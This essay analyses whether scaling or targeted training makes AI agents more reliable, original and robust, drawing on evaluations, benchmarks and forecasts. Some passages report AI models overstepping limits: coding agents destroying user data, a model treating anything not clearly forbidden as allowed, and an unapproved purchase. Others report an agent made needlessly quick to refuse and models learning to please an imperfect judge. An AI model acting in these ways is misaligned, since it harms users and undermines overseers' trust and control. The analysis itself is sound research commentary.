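The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after one day, without anyone needing to read it. Number theorists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement, and several proof checkers confirmed that the proof is valid. Two of those checkers have been mathematically proven to be unable to accept a false proof.

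Another proof of the hypothesis appeared on the same day, a 940-page draft written by a person, Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. The draft was much easier to read than Alpöge's code, but nobody could run it through a proof checker.

### When variation between attempts helps

A proof checker makes an unreliable model far more useful because it can pick out a correct proof from many failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, independent of the others. A thousand attempts then have a 63% chance of including a correct proof, and five thousand have a 99% chance. The relevant measure is therefore pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

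If nobody checks the answers, a user who takes the first one will be wrong 999 times in a thousand. The relevant measure in that case is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, and the variation that helped the mathematician makes the system unreliable for this user.

Most work falls between these extremes because someone can judge the results, but imperfectly. Suppose two agents propose research ideas whose true quality we could score from 0 to 100. The steady agent's ideas average 60 with a standard deviation of 5, and the varied agent's average 50 with a standard deviation of 15. Each agent proposes 100 ideas, and a judge picks the one that looks best.

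If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An imperfect judge captures only part of this gain. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, the chosen idea has an average quality of

m + 2.5 × r × s,

where m is the agent's mean and s its standard deviation.

| Judge's correlation with true quality | Steady agent's chosen idea | Varied agent's chosen idea |
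|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than chance) | 60 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 65 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 (perfect) | 72.5 | 87.5 |

The varied agent is better only if the judge's correlation is above 0.4. Generating more ideas helps both agents when the judge is good, but doesn't help either when the judge picks at random. Companies can therefore use computation to produce original work wherever they have a good judge, and the gains shrink as the judge gets worse.

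A checker can also help during the search. The agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe proposes proof strategies and checks each step in Lean. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A complete attempt would succeed once in ten billion tries. If the model could check each step before going on, it would need about 100 tries at individual steps. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards the goal. Choosing a promising direction still takes judgement, and in the Riemann proof much of that judgement came from Alpöge.

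Experiments can also check ideas, but they are slow and expensive. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that proposed ripasudil, a drug already used for glaucoma, as a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. People ran the laboratory tests, and the drug had the predicted effect on retinal cells. Only trials in patients could show whether it treats the disease.

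If one hypothesis in a thousand were right and each test cost $10,000, a laboratory would spend about $10 million per discovery. Raising the share of correct hypotheses to one in fifty would cut that to $500,000. An agent for experimental science therefore needs to judge ideas better before testing them than an agent for mathematics does. AISI's proposed measure, the share of AI-generated hypotheses that hold up, is a better way to evaluate such an agent than a list of its best discoveries.

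### How good is AI's judgement without a checker?

In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it made "poor choices around which metrics of success to focus on" and which information to prioritise. Testing the finished code might never reveal these errors of judgement.

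By September, METR was using a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report on it. METR (2026) describes the task in an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) later judged Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above an earlier Claude model, but limited this judgment to "verifiable tasks". METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it wasn't certain.

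In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

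These two findings could both be true, because a design could meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using. If that is what METR meant, the headline result of zero useful designs doesn't reflect the real progress models made. It would also mean that models can improve for a year at a task that is hard to check without becoming useful at it.

In another task, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. METR has used a dataset of such arguments called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), from the non-profit Redwood Research. According to Epoch AI, it contains 1,461 arguments against positions in fields such as decision theory and AI safety, with 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. This score therefore estimates the judge's correlation in the table above for philosophical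 arguments, using expert opinion as a proxy for true quality.

Expert opinion is a noisy standard. With 2,140 ratings for 1,461 arguments, more than half of the arguments must have only one rating. If two experts' ratings of the same argument had a correlation of 0.5, and their errors were independent, a perfect judge would score only about 71 against a single expert (100 × √0.5), and another expert would score 50. So a model could match a typical expert on this test and still be far from a perfect judge, and a score well below 100 needn't mean its judgement is poor.

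In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) argues that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and uncheckable work is closing quickly. He projects that models will match experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. He argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. He also cites a test of legal work on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November, and a New York Times quiz in which readers preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time.

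This is good evidence that models are improving at work that is hard to check. It is weaker evidence of originality, because a legal task can require great care but no new ideas, and readers can like a passage because it is familiar. Todd's most relevant example is a test of "research taste", in which models design experiments to find the best way of training another model. Better designs reach the same result with less computation. But that saving can be measured, so developers could train models for it much as they train them for mathematics. Todd acknowledges that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

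Epoch AI found the same divide when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. Progress accelerated on three measures, which focused mainly on programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy and companies had deliberately sought to improve. It didn't accelerate on WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write code for unusual machine-learning problems, even though a computer can score the test. Epoch suggests that recent training hadn't focused on the test's setup, in which models have no external tools, but warns that it has too little early data to be sure. If that explanation is right, an automatic check isn't enough, and developers also have to train for that kind of task.

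A better judge could help extend reinforcement learning to subjects that have no proof checker. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual arguments, and proposes using such judges to provide training rewards. But a model trained this way would learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong.

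### Open-ended answers that all sound alike

A search also needs different ideas to choose from. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how models answer 26,000 real requests with no single right answer. Models repeated themselves, and different companies' models gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver.

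This similarity can cancel much of the benefit of repeated attempts. If a thousand attempts produce a thousand different ideas, each with a one in a thousand chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63%. If they produce only 20 different ideas, that chance falls to 2%. Using several companies' models helps little if they all produce the same 20 ideas.

The automatic judges' scores also agreed less well with people's ratings when people disagreed about which answer was better. Original work often divides opinion at first, so a judge that works well on conventional answers may be least dependable on unusual ones.

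Training seems to cause part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that in mathematics, reinforcement learning reduced the number of strategies a model used per question, though some of the remaining strategies were new. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) blame another stage, in which models learn from people's preferences. People tend to prefer familiar text, so the model learns to give its most typical answer.

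A user can get more varied answers from a model without further training by asking for several at once, each with an estimate of its probability. In creative writing, this made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and more capable models benefited more. So the models still had much of their variety, but ordinary requests didn't bring it out.

Developers can also reward variety directly. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for quality by a measure of how much an answer differs from the model's other answers to the same request. If a model writes eight equally good stories and seven share a plot, the eighth keeps its full reward because it differs from all the others. Each of the seven gets a seventh as much because it differs from only one other story.

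Training models for both quality and difference produced better and more novel answers than training for quality alone. In competition mathematics, it improved success on a single attempt and over many attempts, probably because the model explored more during training. Variety and reliability therefore don't always conflict. But an irrelevant answer can score as high on difference as a fresh idea, so the method still needs a good measure of quality.

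### Does mathematics show originality in general?

One optimistic reading of the mathematical results is that models now have original ideas in general, and mathematics is simply where people can recognise them. A proof checker can only accept or reject what a model offers, so the successful ideas must have come from the models and the people guiding them. The same models may well have equally good ideas about economics or biology that nobody has picked out from the bad ones.

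The sceptical reading is that training with automatic checks has made models good at mathematics in particular. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Their answers to open-ended questions are also similar, which is evidence against their having many hidden ideas, although *Verbalized Sampling* shows that ordinary requests make models look less varied than they are.

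The evidence supports the optimistic reading for solving problems, but not yet for deciding which problems are worth solving. Mathematicians agreed long ago that answers to the famous open problems would matter, so a model working on one only has to produce something new and correct. A scientist who proposes a new theory, or a METR researcher who designs a new test, also has to judge whether the question is a good one, and METR saw Mythos 5 go wrong in that judgment.

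The mathematical results also depended on extensive human preparation. According to Huxiu, volunteers and researchers have been building the Mathlib library since 2017, and it has grown to more than a million lines. General methods used this work but didn't replace it. Most sciences have no comparable library, let alone business strategy or fiction.

Even in mathematics, people want more than a correct answer. Most of a great proof's value usually lies in the methods it gives other mathematicians, and checking the Riemann proof can't show whether it contains any that people will be able to use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expects that extracting the ideas from its 17 million lines will take years.

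## Does work aimed at one weakness pay off?

Work aimed at one weakness usually reduces it, sometimes by a lot. But the gains often shrank on new kinds of task, and in some experiments a larger model did as well or better without such work. Whether the work is worth doing therefore depends on how soon a better model will arrive and whether it will have the same weakness.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) makes the best-known argument against targeted work. It draws on 70 years of AI research and has four steps:

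1. Researchers often try to build their own knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even get in the way.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses ever more computation for search and learning.

The argument depends on computation getting cheaper. If the amount available were fixed, adding human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But much more computation becomes available "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project".

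In chess, most researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Programs beat top Go players 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods of finding edges and shapes.

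In each of these fields, researchers agreed on the goal, and the score measured most of what they wanted. A chess program that blunders in one game out of ten loses those games, so any method that makes it win more also removes blunders. But an average success rate may not show how reliable an agent is. The steady and erratic agents described earlier both succeed 80% of the time, so a method that only raises the average does not favour the steady one.

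Sutton's argument is also about how a system reaches its goal, not which goal people should set. A hand-written rule for handling a failed search is the kind of built-in knowledge he expects general methods to overtake. Rewarding a model for stating its confidence honestly is different, because people choose the goal but the model learns how to meet it, and more computation still helps. The Bitter Lesson is therefore a good argument against fixed rules and workflows, but a weak one against choosing what to measure and reward.

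Even for rules and workflows, the lesson is a pattern in past research and doesn't show how long they will stay useful. A company that needs a dependable refund agent this year may gain from a rule that will be useless in two years.

### Do all abilities rise together?

If a single ability drove performance on everything, general methods might raise reliability along with the rest. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

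Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the best single weighted sum of benchmark scores explains about half the variation between models. All the main benchmarks contribute positively to it. The next-best sum is only borderline significant. Models score high on it when they are good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top scorers are all Claude models, hence "Claudiness".

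Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

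Some of the correlation comes from models improving over time. A 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost anything, so benchmarks that cover many years of models will rank them similarly. If release date explained 73% of the variation in each of two otherwise unrelated scores, their correlation would be about 0.73.

This evidence can't show that reliability belongs to the common factor, because the scores measure average or best performance. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, because it is meant to measure the upper end of what a model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) uses a hacking test called CVE-Bench to measure "consistency in operations", but the score is the average success rate over three runs, so a steady agent and an erratic one can get the same score.

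The correlation of about 0.9 between accuracy and reliability in the Princeton results is more relevant, but part of it comes from the formulas used to calculate them. A better test is to compare how well models with equal average success cope when something goes wrong. An experiment with broken tools, described below, allows that comparison.

### Training for the same answer in different words

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained small open models to restate a multiple-choice question in their own words and check that their answer stayed the same. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions varied across wordings of the same question, with an average standard deviation of 22 percentage points. Training reduced this to 16, but the figure for the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model was 11 without this training.

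This comparison is slightly biased against the small model, because Choi kept only questions on which it had been inconsistent. Even so, a company that could afford the larger model would probably have gained more by switching to it. In mathematics, training cut the small model's variation from 26 points to 20, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%.

In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) avoided that loss on most of their tests. They ask a model the same question in several wordings, take the majority answer as correct and train the model to give that answer for every wording, so nobody has to supply the right answers. Over 11 sets of questions, agreement between wordings rose by 11.6% on average, and F1, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9%.

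These gains also carried over to new material. When Hejabi and colleagues trained a model on one set of questions and tested it on another, accuracy improved in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64. Consistency also improved for types of wording not seen in training. Like voting, the method will entrench an error if the majority is wrong. Skipping questions without a clear majority reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

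Sometimes the inconsistency starts outside the model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) studies systems that look up documents before they answer. On one set of trivia questions, the documents retrieved for two wordings of the same question typically overlapped by about a third. When the researchers gave the model the same documents for every wording, the consistency of its answers rose from 78% to 89%. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for giving similar answers to different wordings, which made it more consistent even when the documents varied.

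### Training agents to cope with broken tools

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, trained agents to recover when their tools fail. They interfered with about 40% of tool calls, up to five times per task. Some of these calls returned an error message, while others returned incomplete, outdated or false data without warning. In some training tasks, the agent could recover by trying again. In others it had to switch to a different tool, and in a third group nothing would work, so it had to stop and pass the task on.

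They also gave the agent notes that listed alternative tools, explained when to retry or give up, and estimated the chance of recovering from each type of error. The software updated these estimates after every task. The table shows how often a small model, Qwen3-4B, completed 402 retail tasks absent from its training.

| Version of the agent | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
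| Trained with faults | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Original with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained with faults, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% |

The notes alone helped more than training alone, and the two together doubled the success rate under faults without reducing normal performance. Ordinary fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no difference. A practical drawback of the notes is that the software can't update its estimates without data on whether each task succeeded, which many companies don't have straight away.

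Chen and colleagues also tested larger models without any of this help. Over the full set of 1,339 retail tasks, their results work out as follows:

| Model | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 65% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained and with notes | 65% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B, original | 64% | 49% |

The two original models were equally successful when the tools worked, but the larger one was twice as successful when they didn't, so average success can hide a large difference in robustness. The comparison also supports general methods, because the larger model, almost 60 times the size of the small one, did slightly better when tools failed than the small one did with all its special training and notes. The small model had trained on some of these tasks, so its 46% may overstate its ability. But size didn't remove the weakness. The larger model still lost 15 percentage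 points when tools failed, and success dropped in 69 of the study's 70 combinations of model and task type.

The targeted work is clearly worthwhile for a company that wants to keep a small, cheap model. The evidence is weaker for companies that already use the largest models, because training and notes helped much less on a larger model. They doubled the success rate under faults for a 4-billion-parameter model, but raised it only from 33.3% to 41.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one.

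This kind of training can take little human labour. *PALADIN* (2025) describes a system that inserts failures into records of agents' work and has GPT-5 write the steps that would recover from them. The system produced more than 50,000 training examples. People chose the weakness and the types of failure, but most of the other work was automated.

### Randomness, unclear instructions and changing plans

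An agent may also fail by chance, because the instructions are unclear, or because it chooses a different plan each time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* tests a remedy for each cause on OSWorld, a set of tasks on an ordinary computer desktop.

To remove randomness, the researchers made three small open models choose their most probable next word every time. The share of tasks that the agents completed in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. When the agents also had to follow a fixed plan, Qwen's share returned to 21.9%, which was little or no improvement over its normal behaviour. UI-TARS did worse with the fixed plan than without it.

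The other remedies helped more. The table shows the share of tasks that three stronger models completed in all three runs.

| Remedy | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Up to five retries without specific feedback | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries with feedback from a simulated user | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
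| Clearer instructions and a plan based on earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, clearer instructions helped slightly more than five retries did. Unclear instructions aren't entirely the agent's fault, because even the most capable agent can't determine which of two reasonable results a customer wants unless it asks or someone tells it. General methods could still help by making agents better at noticing when to ask.

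These gains are probably larger than a business would see, because real customers rarely know exactly what they want. In the test, the researchers used the scoring program to clarify the instructions, and the simulated user could see how the attempt had scored.

Feedback helped the weakest model, Kimi, the most, adding 28 percentage points, and the strongest, Claude, the least, adding 9. Plans based on earlier runs made Claude less reliable than clear instructions alone. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, and the system that wrote the plans missed some of the code's effects. A remedy that suits one model's way of working can therefore make another less reliable, as Sutton would expect.

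### Asking before acting

A person can also catch an agent's mistakes before they do harm. Before adding safeguards to Operator, its web-browsing agent, OpenAI ran the model on 100 typical tasks, such as shopping and managing email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, such as an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

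OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. It estimates that this reduced the risk by about 90%. If the reduction applied equally to all errors, the more serious ones would fall from five in 100 tasks to one in 200, a gain of one nine of reliability.

On a separate set of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. The 8% it missed make incidents like Operator's unapproved purchase less surprising. Asking for confirmation also doesn't change the agent's error rate. It depends on a person reading the question before clicking "yes", so it can't make an agent safe to leave alone.

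### Do the gains last?

Training with faults carried over only weakly to other kinds of work. After training on retail tasks, Chen and colleagues' small model improved under faults by 2.7 percentage points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use, with no clear change on telecoms tasks. Notes written for the new field raised the two gains to 9.0 and 5.0 points, but someone has to write them for each field.

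A new model may also need the same training again. When OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with o3, a stronger reasoning model, it still had to fine-tune o3 on additional safety data to teach it when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. Repeating the work should be easier than the first time, because a company can reuse its data and tests.

OpenAI noticed that its coding agents were more likely to destroy data when they came across changes a user had made. During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions. Four successive earlier models had scored 0.66, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.76, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI.

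Later models did not keep improving on every measure. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions in 0.019% of cases, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed this to the model's tendency to push to finish tasks and to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. The results show that a more capable model can be worse in one respect than its predecessor, but they don't prove that the training wore off, because the rate is still very low and the simulations differ from the earlier test.

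In other cases, a better model makes a special scaffold unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 needed a scaffold containing game-specific knowledge to do well on one of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, while GPT-6 Astra later mastered nearly all of them without one. Astra still needed software that preserved its earlier reasoning, but that software provides memory for any task. The difference between the two scaffolds matches Sutton's distinction between building in discoveries and building in the means to make them.

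### What targeted work can make worse

A reward for consistency can make a model repeat the same wrong or uselessly general answer. It can also suppress legitimate variety, since an open question may have more than one good answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* therefore adds a reward for accuracy where the right answer is known.

Consistency can also conflict with exploration. The Qwen model that became less reliable without randomness may have lost some of its ability to adapt to slight changes on the screen. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always takes the same route is easier to audit but may cope less well with an unexpected obstacle. They suggest leaving consistency of action out of the overall score when flexibility matters more.

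Training an agent to persist when tools fail could lead it to send too many requests to a service that is already failing. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues gave no reward for any attempt in which the agent made the same call four or more times. They also didn't reward the agent for stopping when a task was impossible, because that might have taught it to give up on tasks it could do. As a result, their experiment can't show that the agent learned when to stop.

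Too much caution can make an agent less useful. OpenAI deliberately made Operator quick to refuse, and in a standard test it avoided needless refusals in only 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Measuring only how often an agent asks for confirmation when it should also rewards too much caution, since an agent that asked before every click would get a perfect score but be almost useless.

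### Why outsiders can't tell which method worked

A company may change the size, training data, reinforcement learning and safety training all at once from one model to the next. Outsiders see only the combined result, so if calibration improves, they can't tell how much of the improvement came from general training.

The destructive-action scores give a rough estimate of the effect of targeted training in one case. The first four coding models improved by about 0.03 per release. If that trend had continued, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 0.79. It scored 0.88, so the targeted training may account for about 0.09. But the earlier models may have had targeted training too, and OpenAI designed the test to measure this remedy, so the scores may not reflect how the agent behaves elsewhere.

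It isn't possible to estimate, even roughly, how much targeted work contributed to the improvements that Rabanser and colleagues measured. OpenAI has disclosed that it trains its agents to avoid harmful actions, but that training concerned users' files and confirmations, while the Princeton team's safety scores cover problems such as wrong refunds and skipped identity checks. Improvements in calibration are no easier to explain, because calibration can improve simply when agents become more accurate.

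Epoch AI notes that companies invest heavily in specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. This suggests that they don't expect every skill to improve by itself. But their spending doesn't settle the matter either, because what a model learns in one industry could still help it in many others.

Academic researchers can separate the causes by training the same model with and without a remedy, as Chen and colleagues did. But they can usually afford to do this only with small models, and a remedy that doubles a small model's success rate may add little to a model many times its size.

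## How would each answer change forecasts of AI progress?

The answer matters most for forecasts of when agents will work unsupervised. Agents that fail often can still help people, and even speed up AI research, as long as someone or something catches the failures. But until agents rarely make mistakes, they can't replace people in jobs where mistakes have serious consequences.

If general methods improve reliability, adaptability and originality together, forecasters can extend a single trend. If each quality needs its own advance, the date when agents have all three depends on the slowest advance. If general methods are enough only where a machine can check the results, agents will improve faster in programming and mathematics than in management and strategy.

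### How long would two more nines take?

If general methods improve everything together, an agent's failure rate on a given task might halve at regular intervals. Going from 90% to 99.9% reliability means cutting the failure rate a hundredfold, from 10% to 0.1%, which takes about 6.6 halvings (log₂ 100).

| Improvement | Halvings needed | One halving every six months | One halving a year |
|---|---|---|---|
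| 90% to 99% | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 90% to 99.9% | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 90% to 99.999% | 13.3 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |

METR's time horizons give some support to both rates. On Hamilton's curve, the failure rate on a fixed task would halve about every six months with the horizons' recent growth, and about once a year with their original, slower growth.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted a return to roughly that slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November update showed no such slowdown.

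Rabanser and colleagues reject a straight-line projection, which would bring full reliability in three years, because they expect each additional nine of reliability (such as going from 99% to 99.9%) to be about as hard as the last. But their view implies slow progress only if the effort companies put in grows slowly. If the first nine takes a year and effort doubles every year, the next three would take about seven, five and four months.

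Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving research, made a similar argument in an October 2025 interview with Patel. He described a "march of nines" in which each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and said Tesla had gained only two or three in his five years there. At that pace, the failure rate halved every six to nine months, which is between the two rates in the table.

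Self-driving cars took a long time to arrive because driving requires very high reliability. Karpathy recalled that a demonstration ride he took around 2014 was flawless. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, didn't open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, and then only in Phoenix. It now operates in several American cities, but most cars still need a driver. The comparison applies less to office work in which people can undo mistakes.

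### If each weakness needs its own advance

Suppose reliability, adaptability and originality each depend on a separate research advance. Each advance takes an average of μ years and is equally likely to arrive in any month until it does. The first of the three then arrives after μ/3 years on average, the next μ/2 years later and the last μ years after that. Having all three takes

μ × (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.83μ.

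If μ is two years, the average wait for all three advances is 3.7 years, with a 6% chance that all three arrive within a year and a 5% chance that the last takes more than eight years. If all eight limitations on AISI's list needed separate advances, the average wait would be 5.4 years. Forecasters would get little warning, because in this model a long wait doesn't mean an advance is any closer.

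The advances may be linked, however. Progress in adaptability might also make agents more reliable, because an agent that learned on the job could learn from its mistakes at a particular company.

Recent history suggests that agents can become much more useful without a separate breakthrough for each weakness. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that in October 2025 many people in the industry thought AI couldn't do significant jobs until it became 100 times more reliable, learned continually or had some other major improvement. By December, tens of thousands of programmers were saying that they could leave agents to do significant projects alone.

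Wiblin saw no progress on the supposed obstacles in those two months, and attributes the improvement in coding agents to more data, more computation and reinforcement learning. That supports the view that general methods will work. But companies had also made coding agents their top priority for reinforcement learning, so the same improvement might not have happened in other kinds of work.

### Assistance needs fewer nines than automation

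Karpathy's own opinion changed just as quickly. In October 2025 he called agents "slop" and expected them to take a decade to work properly. Wiblin reports that two months later Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". This doesn't refute the march of nines, because a programmer can review an agent's code before using it, unlike a passenger in a driverless car, who can't review the steering in advance.

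Suppose a task takes an employee an hour, which costs $60, and checking an agent's work takes ten minutes, which costs $10. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the employee redoes the rest, the average labour cost per task is $10 + 0.2 × $60, or $22, so the agent is already very useful. At 99%, the average is $10.60, nearly all of it for checking.

To save that cost too, the company has to let the agent work unchecked. Checking is worthwhile as long as the agent's failure rate, multiplied by the extra cost of a failure nobody catches, is more than $10. The company can therefore stop checking at a 99% success rate if that extra cost is $1,000, at 99.9% if it is $10,000 and at 99.999% if it is $1 million. Some fields need far higher reliability, such as aviation, which Rabanser and colleagues note aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

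Sales of AI can therefore grow quickly while few jobs disappear. Once agents become reliable enough for a job, its automation could come suddenly. Rabanser and colleagues think the gap between capability and reliability may be one reason AI hasn't affected the labour market as quickly as some people predicted.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how much can depend on this distinction. Two of its five scenarios assume the same level of ability, with AI matching most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most tasks, many new roles appear and the economy booms. In the other, companies remove people from most tasks, causing widespread job losses.

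### How forecasters treat reliability

Some of the best-known forecasting models account for reliability only indirectly. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a model that predicts when AI will fully automate programming. The project defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

The model originally expressed the required level of ability as a METR time horizon. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% time horizon from three years to one. After this and other changes, his median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

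A forecast that an agent will complete year-long tasks 80% of the time implies much higher reliability on short tasks, but how much higher depends on the failure curve assumed. If a working year is 2,000 hours and the failure rate is constant, the agent would complete nine-hour tasks 99.9% of the time. On Hamilton's curve, it would reach 99.9% only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

The group now prefers to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. This measure accounts for the time they spend finding and fixing an agent's mistakes.

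METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, avoids time horizons. Kwa points out that one assumption about how horizons grow could move the AI Futures Project's date for automated programming from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model has eight parameters instead of 33, and none represents reliability, adaptability or originality.

A single number, f, stands for the share of AI research and development that AI can automate. People do the rest, so if the automated part takes almost no time, the whole process goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a speed-up of 1.33 to 2 times. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it.

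Progress in the model depends on effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Once f is high, each tenfold cut in the work left to people requires about the same proportional increase in effective compute. This is close to Rabanser and colleagues' assumption that each nine is as hard as the last.

Kwa still expects 99% automation in about 2032, because the starting assumptions have effective compute growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, each further nine of automation, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take between 16 months and just under four years, depending on how easily greater ability turns into automation.

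The model uses one number for every kind of ability, so its forecasts depend on them rising together. If original research needed a separate advance, f might stall. If it stalled at 90%, for example, the speed-up could never exceed tenfold, however good agents became at everything else.

Other forecasters describe several possible futures without choosing among them. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out four:

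| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours | False statements and poor robustness make it less reliable, and it needs detailed instructions and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | People define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Weak continual learning and trouble with complex real-world situations |
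| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Robots still mostly lag behind people |

In "Progress continues", agents handle much longer tasks but still learn poorly on the job, so Hobbs and colleagues don't assume that all qualities improve together. They considered all four scenarios plausible but gave no probabilities, and their evidence ended in October 2025. Agents can now finish some software tasks that take a person a working week, so AI has already gone beyond the first scenario, at least in software.

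### Why research can tolerate more failures

If an agent proposes 100 ways to improve a training method and 95 of them fail, the laboratory can discard the failures and keep the five improvements. A company whose agent issues wrong refunds can't discard them in the same way.

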